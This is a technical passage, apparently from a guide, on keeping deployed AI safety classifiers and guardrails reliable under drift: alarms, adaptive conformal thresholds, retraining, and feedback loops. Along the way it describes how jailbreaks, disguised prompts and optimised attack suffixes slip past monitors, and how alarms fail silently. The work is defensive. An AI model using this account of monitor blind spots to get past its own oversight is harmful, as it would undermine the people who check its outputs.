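The naive band was useless here, but the valid one was slow, needing 7,156 steps, which would take 36 days at 200 labels a day. This was partly because the noise increased gradually and partly because the labels were divided among ten slices, which left only about 716 for the slice that raised the alarm.

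Shihab and Habib also simulated how wide such bands have to be for normally distributed data. Their results imply the following numbers of labels per slice, relative to a single look at one slice with the same margin of error:

| Slices | Monitoring for 100 steps | Monitoring for 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |
| 16 | 3.7 times | 4.4 times |
| 256 | 5.0 times | 5.9 times |

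Once an operator is checking continuously, monitoring for longer adds little burden. Monitoring more groups adds a larger one, and each group needs its own labels. An operator with few labels should therefore choose a short list of groups in advance.

### Why the alarm needs a frozen reference

If an adaptive policy's alarm compares new data only with recent data, a slow shift can go unnoticed.

Suppose that harmless scores in the running example rise by 0.01 every day. After 100 days they have risen by 1, and the false-positive rate at the original threshold is 9.2%. But the KS statistic between consecutive days is only about 0.004. That is below 0.006, the level that chance alone exceeds 5% of the time with 100,000 scores a day. Comparing each day's scores with the first day's instead gives a statistic above 0.006 within two days.

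Adjusting the threshold can hide the shift further. If the operator raises it a little each day to keep the workload at 1,370 alerts, the alert count stays the same while the detection rate falls from 75% to 40%. The operator can still adjust the threshold as the traffic changes, but the alarm needs a *frozen reference*, a stored set of cases or a measured error rate that stays fixed.

Several of the methods above use a fixed reference. Leong freezes the reference scores before monitoring begins, and Zhang and colleagues compare errors with a fixed rate from before deployment. Shihab and Habib measure a baseline for each slice in advance. Once WATCH begins to adapt, it stops adding new cases to its stored set and changes only the weights of the cases already there.

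A frozen reference needs enough data to be accurate. In simulations of a betting test that compares scores with a reference average, Leong found false-alarm rates of 1.0% to 4.5% when the average came from 500 scores, and 0.2% to 2.2% when it came from 2,000.

For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling reference, which moves forward with the traffic, because harmless changes will accumulate until a frozen reference triggers constant alarms. But a rolling reference can miss slow shifts, so an operator could run both and divide the allowed false-alarm rate between the two tests. When the frozen reference becomes outdated, the operator should check fresh labels before replacing it, so that any existing damage doesn't become part of the new baseline.

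## Adjusting thresholds while the system runs

After an alarm, the operator has to decide whether to move the threshold. Some methods remove the need for this decision by adjusting the threshold after every case. The best known is *adaptive conformal inference*, which builds on the conformal prediction described earlier. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021).

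### Moving the error target

Suppose an AI system sorts a company's emails by scoring how badly each category fits. *Split conformal prediction* sets a threshold for these scores using a calibration set of labelled emails kept out of training. With 999 calibration emails and a target error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th-lowest of the scores given to the emails' true categories. For each new email, the system lists every category that scores at or below the threshold. An error is a list that omits the true category. If the list has exactly one category, the system files the email, and otherwise a person does.

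Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a related method to set a fixed threshold for a monitor that checks language-model outputs. With 199 safe calibration outputs and a 5% target for false alarms, the method allows nine of those outputs to be flagged, because (9 + 1) ÷ 200 = 5%. In tests on mathematics problems and harmful conversations, the method kept the average false-alarm rate within its target. But it assumes that the data seen in deployment resemble the calibration data.

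Adaptive conformal inference drops that assumption. It replaces the fixed 5% with a level αₜ that changes after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here α is the target, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, an error lowers the level by 0.0095 and a correct result raises it by 0.0005. The first five emails might go like this:

| Email | Level | Threshold (rank among stored scores) | True category on the list? | Next level |
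|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 950th | Yes | 0.0505 |
| 2 | 0.0505 | 950th | Yes | 0.0510 |
| 3 | 0.0510 | 949th | No | 0.0415 |
| 4 | 0.0415 | 959th | No | 0.0320 |
| 5 | 0.0320 | 968th | Yes | 0.0325 |

The two errors raise the threshold, so the lists get longer and more emails go to people. It takes 19 correct results to lower the threshold as much as one error raises it, so the error rate settles at one in twenty.

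Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, with a target of 90% coverage. They ordered about 3,000 counties by time zone, roughly as results arrive on election night. When the time zone changed, coverage fell well below 90% with a fixed threshold but stayed close to 90% with the adaptive one. They also forecast how much share prices would fluctuate. The adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks they examined, but they feature four on which the fixed method clearly failed.

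A fixed threshold can also become too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026), a study of the running costs of AI agents, set a cost limit using short conversations and applied it to long ones. The fixed limit covered 98.8% of cases instead of the intended 90%, so the system rejected work needlessly. Adaptive conformal inference brought coverage back to 90.0%.

### What the long-run bound guarantees

The method has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an attacker. Adding up the updates over N cases gives

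final level = starting level + γ × (N × target − number of errors)

The final level can't be far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the threshold is infinite and every category is on the list, so no error can occur and the level rises again. Above 1, the list is empty, so every case is an error and the level falls. The gap between the average error rate and the target is therefore at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) ÷ (γ × N)

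where α₁ is the starting level. With a start at 0.05 and a step size of 0.01, this is 0.96 ÷ 0.01N, or 96 ÷ N.

- After 1,000 cases, the average error rate is within 9.6 percentage points of the target, so it could be as high as 14.6%.
- After 10,000 cases, it is within about 1 point, so it lies between 4% and 6%.

The bound is useful for a service that receives the outcomes of 10,000 cases a day. An operator who labels 200 cases a day would need 50 days to get the assurance that the service gets in one.

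Even then, the guarantee covers only the average. Suppose the email system receives 1,900 very easy emails in a row, such as automatic receipts, and makes no errors. The level climbs by 0.0005 after each email and reaches 1.0. When ordinary emails return, the threshold is far too low, and the system gets about 65 of the next 100 wrong. The average error rate over all 2,000 emails is still only 3.3%, which is below the target.

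The guarantee doesn't hold for each group separately either. If 90% of emails are in English with an error rate of 3%, and the other 10% are in Spanish with an error rate of 23%, the overall rate is 5%.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, add that a method can meet a long-run target without using any information about the data. For example, the email system could list every category for 19 emails and none for the twentieth. They propose judging methods by how far the chance of coverage is from the target at each moment. Their method updates the calibration set when a test detects drift. They prove that it does nearly as well as any method could, assuming the cases are independent.

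Other variants seek to control errors over shorter periods or within groups. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) describes methods that limit a measure of loss over every time interval, but notes that this doesn't directly guarantee coverage. It also describes *multivalid* methods, which control coverage for each group and each range of thresholds if the scores are spread smoothly enough. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends guarantees like those of Gibbs and Candès to groups. As with monitoring by slice, each group needs its own labels.

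### Choosing the step size

A larger step size reacts faster but makes the threshold less stable. The table below assumes a target and starting level of 0.05.

| Step size | Change after one error | Errors in a row until the threshold is infinite | Guaranteed gap after 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.00095 | 53 | 9.5 points |
| 0.01 | −0.0095 | 6 | 1.0 point |
| 0.1 | −0.095 | 1 | 0.1 points |

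With a step size of 0.1, a single error makes the system list every category for the next nine emails, so people have to file all nine emails themselves. But this step size has the best guarantee, so an operator who chose by the guarantee alone would get a system that swings between listing every category and listing too few.

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments because it gave fairly stable levels that still followed the shifts. In a simplified model, they find that the best step size is the square root of twice the average change in the ideal level from one case to the next. If the ideal level moves by 0.00005 per case, the step size should be √0.0001 = 0.01. If it moves 100 times as fast, the step size should be 0.1. The operator doesn't know this speed in advance, so the formula is only a guide. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi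 and Brandt (2026) list later variants that adjust the step size during operation, combine several versions of the method, or use ideas from control theory.

Coverage also depends on how errors are scored. When Gibbs and Candès measured their share-price errors without scaling them to the market's current volatility, coverage swung much further from the target. A larger step size only partly fixed this.

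### Labels that arrive late or only for alerts

Every update requires knowing whether the last case was an error. For a monitor, whether a case counts as an error depends on which type of error the operator wants to control.

The operator can control the false-positive rate while the system runs. Reviewers identify which alerts are false, and the operator can assume that every request below the threshold is harmless. In the running example, that assumption is wrong for only 125 of 98,630 requests. But as the first section showed, holding the false-positive rate steady after the inputs shift can let many more harmful requests through.

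Using the same labels to control missed harm is dangerous. Suppose the operator wants the monitor to miss 25% of harmful requests, with a step size of 0.01, and sets the threshold so that a share αₜ of stored harmful scores lies below it. Reviewers see only alerts, so they confirm only harmful requests that the monitor caught. Each confirmed request raises αₜ by 0.0025, and nothing lowers it because the operator's records contain no misses. The threshold therefore keeps rising, and after 500 harmful requests, or one day, the detection rate has fallen from 75% to about 21%.

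Another problem is that late labels slow the method's learning. El Halabi and Brandt show that if labels arrive τ cases late, the method splits into τ separate sequences, each of which learns only from its own cases. With a delay of ten cases, the bound above comes within 1 point after 100,000 cases instead of 10,000. If labels took a day to arrive in a service with 100,000 requests a day, each sequence would get one update a day, and the bound would take 26 years to come within 1 point.

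In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, the effect of delayed labels often depended on how long past errors remained informative. Labels that arrive a week late can still help if conditions change over months, but not if they change every day. Comparing the delay with how long errors remained informative explained performance well in one type of simulated data and less well in two others.

Operators can also manage with fewer labels. The method in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) keeps a long-run guarantee when labels arrive only some of the time. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026), the system either makes a prediction whose outcome nobody ever checks or hands the case to a person or stronger model for a label. It chooses at random which cases to hand over. Each label shows how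 every possible threshold would have done on that case, so the method avoids the problem of learning only from alerts.

Skalse and colleagues tested this on prompts sorted into 14 classes, one safe and 13 for types of risk. They trained the classifier on ordinary prompts. Its accuracy was 79% on those prompts but fell to 59% on prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, produced shorter lists of classes than the new method at similar coverage. But the gap was small, considering that the new method received labels for only about 5% of prompts.

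The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. For the 6,404 rewritten prompts and the 32 thresholds used in the comparison, it ensures only that expected coverage is at most 25 percentage points below the chosen level. It also assumes that the attacker fixes all the prompts in advance, but real attackers can change their wording after seeing what the service blocks.

### Weighting old data to resemble new data

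*Weighted conformal prediction* needs no new labels. It reweights the stored cases to match the new traffic, as Prinster and colleagues do in *WATCH*:

weight of x = P_new(x) ÷ P_old(x)

Suppose 80% of stored harmless requests came from individuals and 20% from businesses, and the new traffic is half and half. Each stored request from an individual then gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and each one from a business gets 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. If the current threshold flags 1% of the requests from individuals and 6% of those from businesses, the false-positive rate is 3.5% with the weights, up from 2.0% without them. The operator can raise the threshold until the weighted rate is back at its target.

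This works only for a covariate shift, and only if the weights are accurate. Text inputs don't come with a simple list of customer types, so operators usually train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights.

Leong tried this on four safety classifiers, using 300 stored prompts and 200 new ones for each test. For three of them, Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, every stored prompt received the same minimum weight of 0.1, which has almost the same effect as using no weights. Their embeddings contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers per prompt, enough detail for the second classifier to separate old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it rated every stored prompt as very unlike the new traffic.

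The failure was silent because the software still returned a threshold. The usual warning sign even looked healthy. The *effective sample size* measures how many cases the weighted data are worth:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

For 300 weights of 0.1, this is 30² ÷ 3 = 300, the highest possible value. Operators normally worry when it is low.

Coverage here is the share of prompts whose true label is in the classifier's prediction set, and the target was 90%. For paraphrased harmful prompts, Llama Guard's coverage was about 18% without weights and 19% with them. DeBERTa's weights did not collapse completely, and they raised its coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%. For prompts with attack suffixes optimised against DeBERTa, the weights raised its coverage by only 2 points.

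Leong partly repaired the collapse with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the embeddings vary most. With 32 dimensions, coverage on public jailbreak prompts rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both models' weights did with 128. Leong did not measure whether the repair restores coverage for the other types of shift.

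The repair may also be less effective than it appears. Leong did not record how often the prediction sets contained both labels. Such a set always includes the correct label but leaves the decision to a person. Also, all the stored prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the test involved more than the covariate shift that the method assumes.

An operator can check for the problem by counting how many weights are at the minimum and by testing the second classifier on prompts it wasn't trained on. When Leong split Text-Moderation's old prompts into two random groups, the second classifier told them apart with 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on other prompts, because it had memorised the training prompts.

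### Meta's lowered thresholds

In a crisis, people may change thresholds by hand. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza, violent and graphic posts surged on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both platforms, uses classifiers to remove posts automatically. The Oversight Board, an independent body that can overrule Meta's decisions on individual posts, reports that Meta temporarily lowered the classifier thresholds for posts from Israel and Gaza, in all languages, under four policies: violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment.

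When Meta had limited capacity for human review, it accepted more wrongful removals in order to miss fewer harmful posts. One wrongful removal was an Instagram video from the second week of November, which the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) describes as showing injured or dead people outside a hospital in Gaza. According to the decision, Meta's systems removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal, with no human review at either stage. After the Board took up the case, Meta concluded that the removal had been a mistake and restored the video behind a warning screen.

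The Board says only that the lower threshold may have contributed to this mistake. Meta's classifiers rejected the appeal with "a high confidence level", so the old threshold might have removed the video too. The lack of human review is the better-documented failure. One video also can't show how many other posts the lower thresholds wrongly removed.

Meta told the Board that the change was temporary, but it had not restored the earlier thresholds by 11 December, more than nine weeks after the attack. Meta was also slow to relax another restriction. It began to allow some footage of hostage-taking around 20 October, but only from accounts on special lists, and extended this to everyone on 16 November.

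Meta did soften one effect of its emergency measures. When its systems removed copies of videos that staff had already judged to break the rules, it withheld the "strikes" that can lead to account suspensions. The Board considered this helpful but insufficient. It accepted that a crisis can justify exceptional temporary measures, but not removing graphic posts that raise awareness of possible war crimes. It repeated its earlier calls for Meta to:

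- develop a principled and transparent framework for moderation in crises
- tell users when automation has removed their posts
- reassess stored videos used for automatic removal if users often appeal successfully against their removal
- preserve evidence of possible atrocities

According to PBS, Meta replied that it had already restored the video and would publish no further updates on the case because the Board had made no recommendations in its decision.

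### Limits, expiry dates and independent samples

Automatic and manual changes need similar safeguards, including a *limit on each change*. In adaptive conformal inference, each update moves the level by less than γ, but a busy service makes thousands of updates an hour, so an operator needs a limit per day as well as per case. If the threshold in the running example can move by at most 0.1 a day, it can move by at most 0.3 during a three-day shock.

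A *limit on total change* keeps small steps from adding up. Operators should measure it from the threshold they originally approved, not from yesterday's. In the earlier example of a slow rise in harmless scores, holding the workload steady cut detection to 40%. If the threshold starts at 2.326 and has to stay between 2.0 and 2.6, detection falls only to 66%. However, alerts rise to about 5,800 a day, which the operator will notice.

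The email system benefits too. If its level has to stay between 0.02 and 0.10, it makes about 8 errors in the first 100 ordinary emails after the easy ones, instead of 65. But limiting the level gives up the long-run guarantee, which holds only if the level can move freely. An operator should therefore treat a level that stays at its limit as an alarm.

If a threshold change has an *expiry date*, the threshold returns to its earlier value on that date unless someone renews the change. For example, suppose a platform has the same scores and volume as the running example and removes flagged posts automatically. During a crisis, the share of posts that are harmful rises from 0.5% to 5%, and the platform lowers its threshold from 2.326 to 1.5.

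| Effect of the lower threshold, per day | During the surge | After the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra harmful posts removed | 917 | 92 |
| Extra harmless posts removed | 5,397 | 5,652 |
| Harmless posts removed per harmful one | 6 | 62 |
| Harmful posts in a random sample of 200 between the two thresholds | 29 | 3 |

Once the surge is over, the same threshold causes about ten times as many wrongful removals per harmful post. The total number of wrongful removals hardly changes, so the platform may not notice. Setting the threshold to expire after two weeks, for example, would make someone check whether it is still needed. The surge may outlast the expiry date, so the decision to renew should be based on newly labeled posts.

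As the last row of the table shows, people review a random sample of posts that score between the old and new thresholds, without seeing the scores. If most of the sample is harmless, the lower threshold is no longer justified. If the operator has raised the threshold instead, the same sample shows the extra harm getting through.

Independent sampling below the threshold is useful even when nobody has changed the threshold. In the running example, reviewing 200 random requests a day from everything below 2.326 would find one missed harmful request every four days. Reviewing 200 a day with scores between 1.5 and 2.326 would find about three a day. The operator should still review some of the lowest-scoring requests, since a new attack may push harmful requests well below 1.5.

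## Retraining or extending the monitor

Sampling requests below the threshold can reveal that the monitor scores harmful requests no higher than harmless ones. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because it changes how many requests the monitor flags but not how it ranks them. Lowering it would add harmful and harmless requests in proportion to their numbers, and since nearly all requests are harmless, nearly all the added alerts would be false.

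Suppose a new kind of harm adds 100 requests a day to the running example, and their scores have the same distribution as those of harmless requests.

| Threshold | False alerts a day | Known harm caught, of 500 | New harm caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 995 | 375 | 1 |
| 1.28 | 9,950 | 479 | 10 |
| 0 | 49,750 | 499 | 50 |

The operator would have to flag half of all harmless requests to catch half of the new harm. The AUROC for the new harm alone is 0.5, no better than chance, but for all harmful requests it is still 0.90. The operator should calculate the AUROC separately for each kind of harm. About 50 labelled examples are enough for a rough estimate, since a monitor that ranks no better than chance will usually have an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58.

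If the detection rate is too low even at the highest false-positive rate that reviewers can handle, the operator has to change the monitor. That can mean updating its weights, giving it extra rules, or correcting its verdicts afterwards.

### Updating the weights when prompts look unfamiliar

Attackers can disguise a harmful request so that it no longer resembles a guardrail's training data. In a small test in *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the guardrail LlamaGuard flagged 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12% to 50% of their disguised versions. The test used a single threshold, so it doesn't show whether a lower one would have helped.

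AdaptiveGuard is a classifier built on GPT-2, an old and very small language model. It looks for unfamiliar prompts and learns from them:

1. It represents each prompt as a list of numbers, f(x), taken from one of its last layers.
2. It measures the distance from f(x) to the average safe training prompt and to the average unsafe one, and keeps the smaller distance.
3. If this exceeds a limit that 99% of training prompts stay below, the prompt counts as unfamiliar.
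4. An unfamiliar prompt triggers an update of the classifier.

The distance is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

Here μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the training prompts spread in each direction. A gap of 3 units counts as a distance of 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 3, but as a distance of 6 where it is 0.5.

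Yang and colleagues update AdaptiveGuard with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. For each of ten kinds of jailbreak, they fed AdaptiveGuard about 50 prompts one at a time and measured detection on 50 others. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, while LlamaGuard, updated in the same way, took a median of four. AdaptiveGuard checks a prompt in 0.01 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the largest LlamaGuard model in the test.

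The first step, detecting unfamiliar prompts, also worked well. The detector caught 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreak prompts, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. But it was trained on over 17,000 other jailbreak prompts as examples of unfamiliar text, so the test provides little evidence of how well it would detect a new kind of harm described in ordinary language.

The harder problem is what to do with unfamiliar prompts that are harmless. Judging by the reported figures, the detector also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts, or 3,500 a day in the running example. Every prompt in the update test was a genuine jailbreak that the detector had caught. In a real service, an operator who treated every unfamiliar prompt as harmful would train the monitor to block new groups of customers. People would have to label the prompts first, and 3,500 a day is more than twice what the review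 team in the earlier example could handle.

### Adding rules from user reports

Some mistakes depend on local rules that no general training set contains. An employee may share routine information with a colleague, for instance, but not a client's insurance details. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, leave the guardrail's weights alone and add written rules to its prompt:

1. Users report wrong decisions, and the software stores each case with the corrected answer.
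2. At the end of the day, a larger language model turns the new reports into at most three broad rules, each recommending that the guardrail allow or refuse something.
3. Where similar cases have different correct answers, the software adds narrow rules describing what separates them.
4. For each new request, the software looks up the rules closest in meaning and shows them to the guardrail. If none qualifies, the guardrail decides as it did before.

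A broad rule based on one mistaken report could cause many wrong decisions, so the software requires evidence before using it. Let s be the number of cases that support the rule and c the number that contradict it. If every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, the rule's accuracy then follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. The software uses the rule only if the 5th percentile of this distribution is at least 0.55. For a rule with no contradictions, that percentile is

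0.05^(1 ÷ (s + 1))

- 1 supporting case: 0.22
- 4 supporting cases: 0.549
- 5 supporting cases: 0.61

A rule needs five supporting cases, or about seven if one case contradicts it. A rule with a single supporting case would look perfect if judged only by its observed accuracy.

The counts can overstate the evidence, though, because a new rule's initial support is the number of that day's reports with the same corrected answer, including any about unrelated matters.

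Kim and colleagues tested the system on two privacy benchmarks and one benchmark of harmful agent behaviour. They simulated five or ten days with 50 or 60 requests a day, and measured performance on separate cases. In some runs, they reversed a share of the reported labels at random. The table gives the average of two *F1 scores*, one for allowing and one for refusing. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R).

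| Method | All reports correct | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged guardrail | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Showing it similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules, no evidence requirement | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

The narrow rules accounted for most of LiSA's advantage over broad rules when all reports were correct. The evidence requirement mattered more when reports were wrong. When 20% of reports were wrong, removing this requirement lowered LiSA's score to 0.854.

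In the simulation, the system received a correction for every mistake, but real users report only the mistakes they notice. A customer whose request is refused will notice at once, while someone harmed by a request that the guardrail allowed may never find out. Relying on real reports would therefore tend to make the guardrail allow more.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that wrong reports may also share a cause. For example, five customers annoyed by the same justified refusal could supply enough support for a bad rule. The software lets an operator demand more evidence for rules that allow than for rules that refuse. This would help, but Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown how well it controls the balance between wrongly allowing and wrongly refusing.

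### Correcting a frozen classifier

A classifier's score may rank cases badly even though its activations contain the information needed to rank them well. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) use this information to correct the classifier's verdicts without changing its weights. Two small probes take the activations as input, one for cases the classifier labeled safe and one for cases it labeled unsafe. Each estimates the probability that the verdict agrees with the operator's written policy, and the software reverses the verdict if that probability is below 50%.

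The reason for two probes is that the two verdicts go wrong in different ways. A "safe" verdict can only be wrong by missing harm, and an "unsafe" verdict only by blocking something harmless. Suppose that a shared probe gives the same score to 100 cases. The classifier called 80 of them safe, and 95% of those verdicts are correct. It called the other 20 unsafe, and only 45% of those are correct. The shared estimate is

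0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%

The software would leave all 100 verdicts unchanged, although most of the "unsafe" ones are wrong. In Sandoval and Topcu's experiments, separate probes outperformed a shared one in all 60 comparisons.

On one dataset, the corrections raised Llama-Guard-3's agreement with the policy from 86.4% to 92.6%. They caught 70% of the unsafe cases it had let through, but also raised the share of harmless cases blocked from 4.9% to 8.0%. A correction that used only the classifier's own confidence score, which is much like moving its threshold, caught 22% of the missed unsafe cases.

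Agreement with the policy, as interpreted by another language model, rose for all six combinations of classifier and dataset. When Sandoval and Topcu compared the verdicts with human labels, agreement rose in four combinations and fell in two, by up to 2.9 percentage points. An operator who trains such a correction on an AI judge's answers should check a sample of those answers by hand.

The same probes also help the operator decide when to retrain:

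1. The software counts the verdicts that the probes rate as doubtful, and raises an alarm if they become more common.
2. The operator labels 300 cases from current traffic and refits the probes.
3. The operator tests the new probes on 300 other labelled cases. They pass if the detection rate is no more than 5 points below its level before the shift and the false-positive rate is no more than 5 points above.
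4. If they fail, the operator labels more cases and tries again, up to four times in total.
5. If the fourth attempt fails, the operator retrains the classifier itself.

A repair takes at least 600 labels, and a failed one takes 1,500. An operator who labels 200 cases a day would need at least three days for a repair and just over a week for one that fails.

Sandoval and Topcu tested the procedure on recorded traffic, to which they added ten kinds of harm that were not in the probes' training data. They ran ten episodes for each kind. New probes passed in 79 of the 100 episodes, including 64 on the first attempt. With as many labels as the dataset could supply, they passed in 87.

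The repairs were less effective than they appear from these counts. The new probes caught more harm than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 successful episodes. In the other 35, they caught the same amount or less, so the alarm led to a round of labelling with no gain in detection. The median gain over all 79 was 1.4 points. A detection rate measured on 300 cases also has a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the 5-point tolerance, so some probes will have passed or failed by luck.

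The probes had failed 13 times, using all 3,720 available labels, so Sandoval and Topcu retrained the classifier. Its detection rate rose by an average of 6.3 points over five runs, but in four of them it blocked too many harmless cases until they refitted the probe. They then repeated the comparison on a test set of 2,820 cases, and the original classifier with a refitted probe also passed. They conclude that the experiment doesn't show retraining was necessary. Before retraining, an operator may therefore benefit more from a larger test set than from trying another probe.

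The method needs access to the classifier's activations, which companies that sell a classifier as an online service may not provide. The alarm is also not very sensitive. It went off when the new harm made up a median of 11.5% of traffic, far above the 0.5% in the running example. It also went off in 14 of 90 streams without any shift.

### Forgetting older protections

Updating a monitor to detect new harm can make it worse at detecting known harm, which machine-learning researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In the running example, suppose retraining raises detection of the new harm from 1 to 80 of the 100 daily requests, but lowers detection of known harm from 375 to 300 of 500. The monitor now catches 380 harmful requests a day instead of 376, but it misses 75 more requests of the known kinds.

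The remedy is to test every update on old cases as well as new ones. Yang and colleagues did this with 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them unsafe. After updates with LoRA, AdaptiveGuard had a median F1 score of 85% on these prompts, compared with 80% when they retrained all of its weights. They conclude that LoRA preserves more of what the classifier had learned.

An F1 score of 80% is less reassuring than it sounds. If Yang and colleagues calculated it for the unsafe class, a guardrail that flagged every prompt would have had a recall of 100%, a precision of 640 ÷ 954 = 67%, and an F1 score of

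2 × 0.67 × 1 ÷ (0.67 + 1) ≈ 80%

The fully retrained version also caught every jailbreak in the test, but a guardrail that blocked everything would do the same, and the published scores can't show whether the retrained version did so. An operator should therefore record the false-positive rate on old harmless cases separately instead of relying on a combined score.

Later updates can also undo earlier ones. Yang and colleagues trained one classifier on all ten kinds of jailbreak in turn, and it caught every test prompt of each kind. They take this as evidence that it remembered the earlier kinds, but they describe testing it on each kind only after training it on that kind. To check for forgetting, they would have needed to retest it on the first kind after training it on the tenth.

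Comparing the old and new versions case by case reveals more than comparing two averages. Suppose that an operator runs both versions on 200 stored harmful cases. The new version misses 15 that the old one caught, and catches 3 that the old one missed. If the update had made no real difference, each of these 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 3 or fewer improvements would be

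(1 + 18 + 153 + 816) ÷ 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.4%

The operator can be fairly sure that the update did damage, even though the detection rate on these cases fell by only 6 points. Sandoval and Topcu compared their retrained classifier with the original on 1,290 older cases, and each run turned 4 to 8 correct verdicts into wrong ones and 3 to 8 wrong verdicts into correct ones. Forgetting was negligible in their test, but they had retrained the classifier only once, on 480 cases.

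The old cases should cover every kind of harm the monitor is supposed to catch, and every large group of harmless users. These cases need the same protection against tampering as the reference set described earlier. The operator should also keep them out of the training data, because a monitor that has memorised them will pass the test even if it misjudges similar cases.

### Self-reinforcing errors and resets

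*Test-time adaptation* updates a model while it is in use, without human labels. One method trains the model on its own confident answers as if they were correct. The model can then adapt quickly to a shift, but the training also reinforces its confident mistakes.

When harm is rare, a monitor's false alarms can outnumber the harmful requests it catches. If the monitor in the running example retrained every night on its own verdicts, it would train on 1,370 requests marked harmful, 995 of which are harmless. It would also train on the 125 harmful requests it missed as examples of safe ones. The next night's verdicts would probably contain more errors of the same kinds. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, warn that updates can amplify a model's errors in this way unless developers work to prevent it.

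In 2023, Press and colleagues reported that a very simple method, which returned the model to its original state at regular intervals, did better than existing methods of continual test-time adaptation. A reset removes whatever errors have built up since the last one. For example, if each nightly update lowered the monitor's detection rate by 1 point, a weekly reset would limit the loss to 7 points, while without resets it would reach 30 points in a month.

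A reset also removes anything useful the monitor has learned. An operator can avoid this by keeping the cases that people have labelled and retraining the original version on all of them, instead of updating the most recent version. LiSA similarly rebuilds its rules regularly from all the reports so far. Kim and colleagues explain that if it only added new rules, old and new ones would overlap and the result would depend on the order the reports arrived in.

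More recent results show that a guardrail can be updated many times without a reset, at least under favourable conditions. Yang and colleagues updated a single classifier about 490 times in a row, and it still learned each new kind of jailbreak. But every update used genuine jailbreaks, so the classifier was never trained on its own wrong verdicts. The test therefore doesn't show that a monitor could safely learn from its own verdicts for months.

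Errors can also build up in the alarm meant to catch them. After each successful repair, Sandoval and Topcu's procedure adds the new kind of harm to the reference traffic, which it treats as normal. In two of the five series of successive shifts they tested, the last kind of harm raised no alarm, after earlier kinds had come to make up 43% and 54% of the reference traffic. Without an alarm, nobody labelled any cases, so nobody could tell how much harm the system was missing. The frozen reference described earlier would still have shown how far the traffic had moved from its original state.

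### When a successful alert changes its own label

Retraining on true outcomes avoids learning from the monitor's own verdicts. But people who act on an alert may prevent the outcome that would have shown it to be correct. This happens often in medicine. For example, if a model predicts that a patient is likely to develop sepsis and treatment prevents it, the hospital's records will show a patient who had the warning signs but did not develop sepsis.

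In these records, the risk for a group of patients that the model flags is

recorded risk = untreated risk × (1 − share of alerts acted on × share of cases that treatment prevents)

Suppose that patients in group A have a 40% risk of sepsis without treatment, and patients in group B have a 25% risk. The model alerts doctors when the risk is above 30%, so it flags only group A. Doctors act on 80% of the alerts, and treatment prevents 60% of the cases it would otherwise have been too late for. The recorded risk in group A is then

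40% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 21%

A model retrained on these records ranks group A below group B and flags neither. If doctors then stop treating group A early, its risk returns to 40%, with about 190 more cases of sepsis per 1,000 patients. Retraining would cause this failure, since the first model was correct throughout. The next round of retraining would restore the alert, and the cycle could begin again.

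Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, describe how clinicians who change their decisions because of an imperfect model also change the distribution of outcomes, P(Y), in the data that hospitals will later use. They call the result "model degradation" in the paper's subtitle.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the effect in a 2023 study, using data from 130,000 patients in two large hospital systems. According to IBTimes UK's *The Unintended Pitfalls of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare*, they wanted to know what happens when a hospital lets a model influence doctors' decisions to benefit patients. They varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how much this helped patients. The model's performance fell severely after retraining, even when doctors used it fairly little and it was not very effective.

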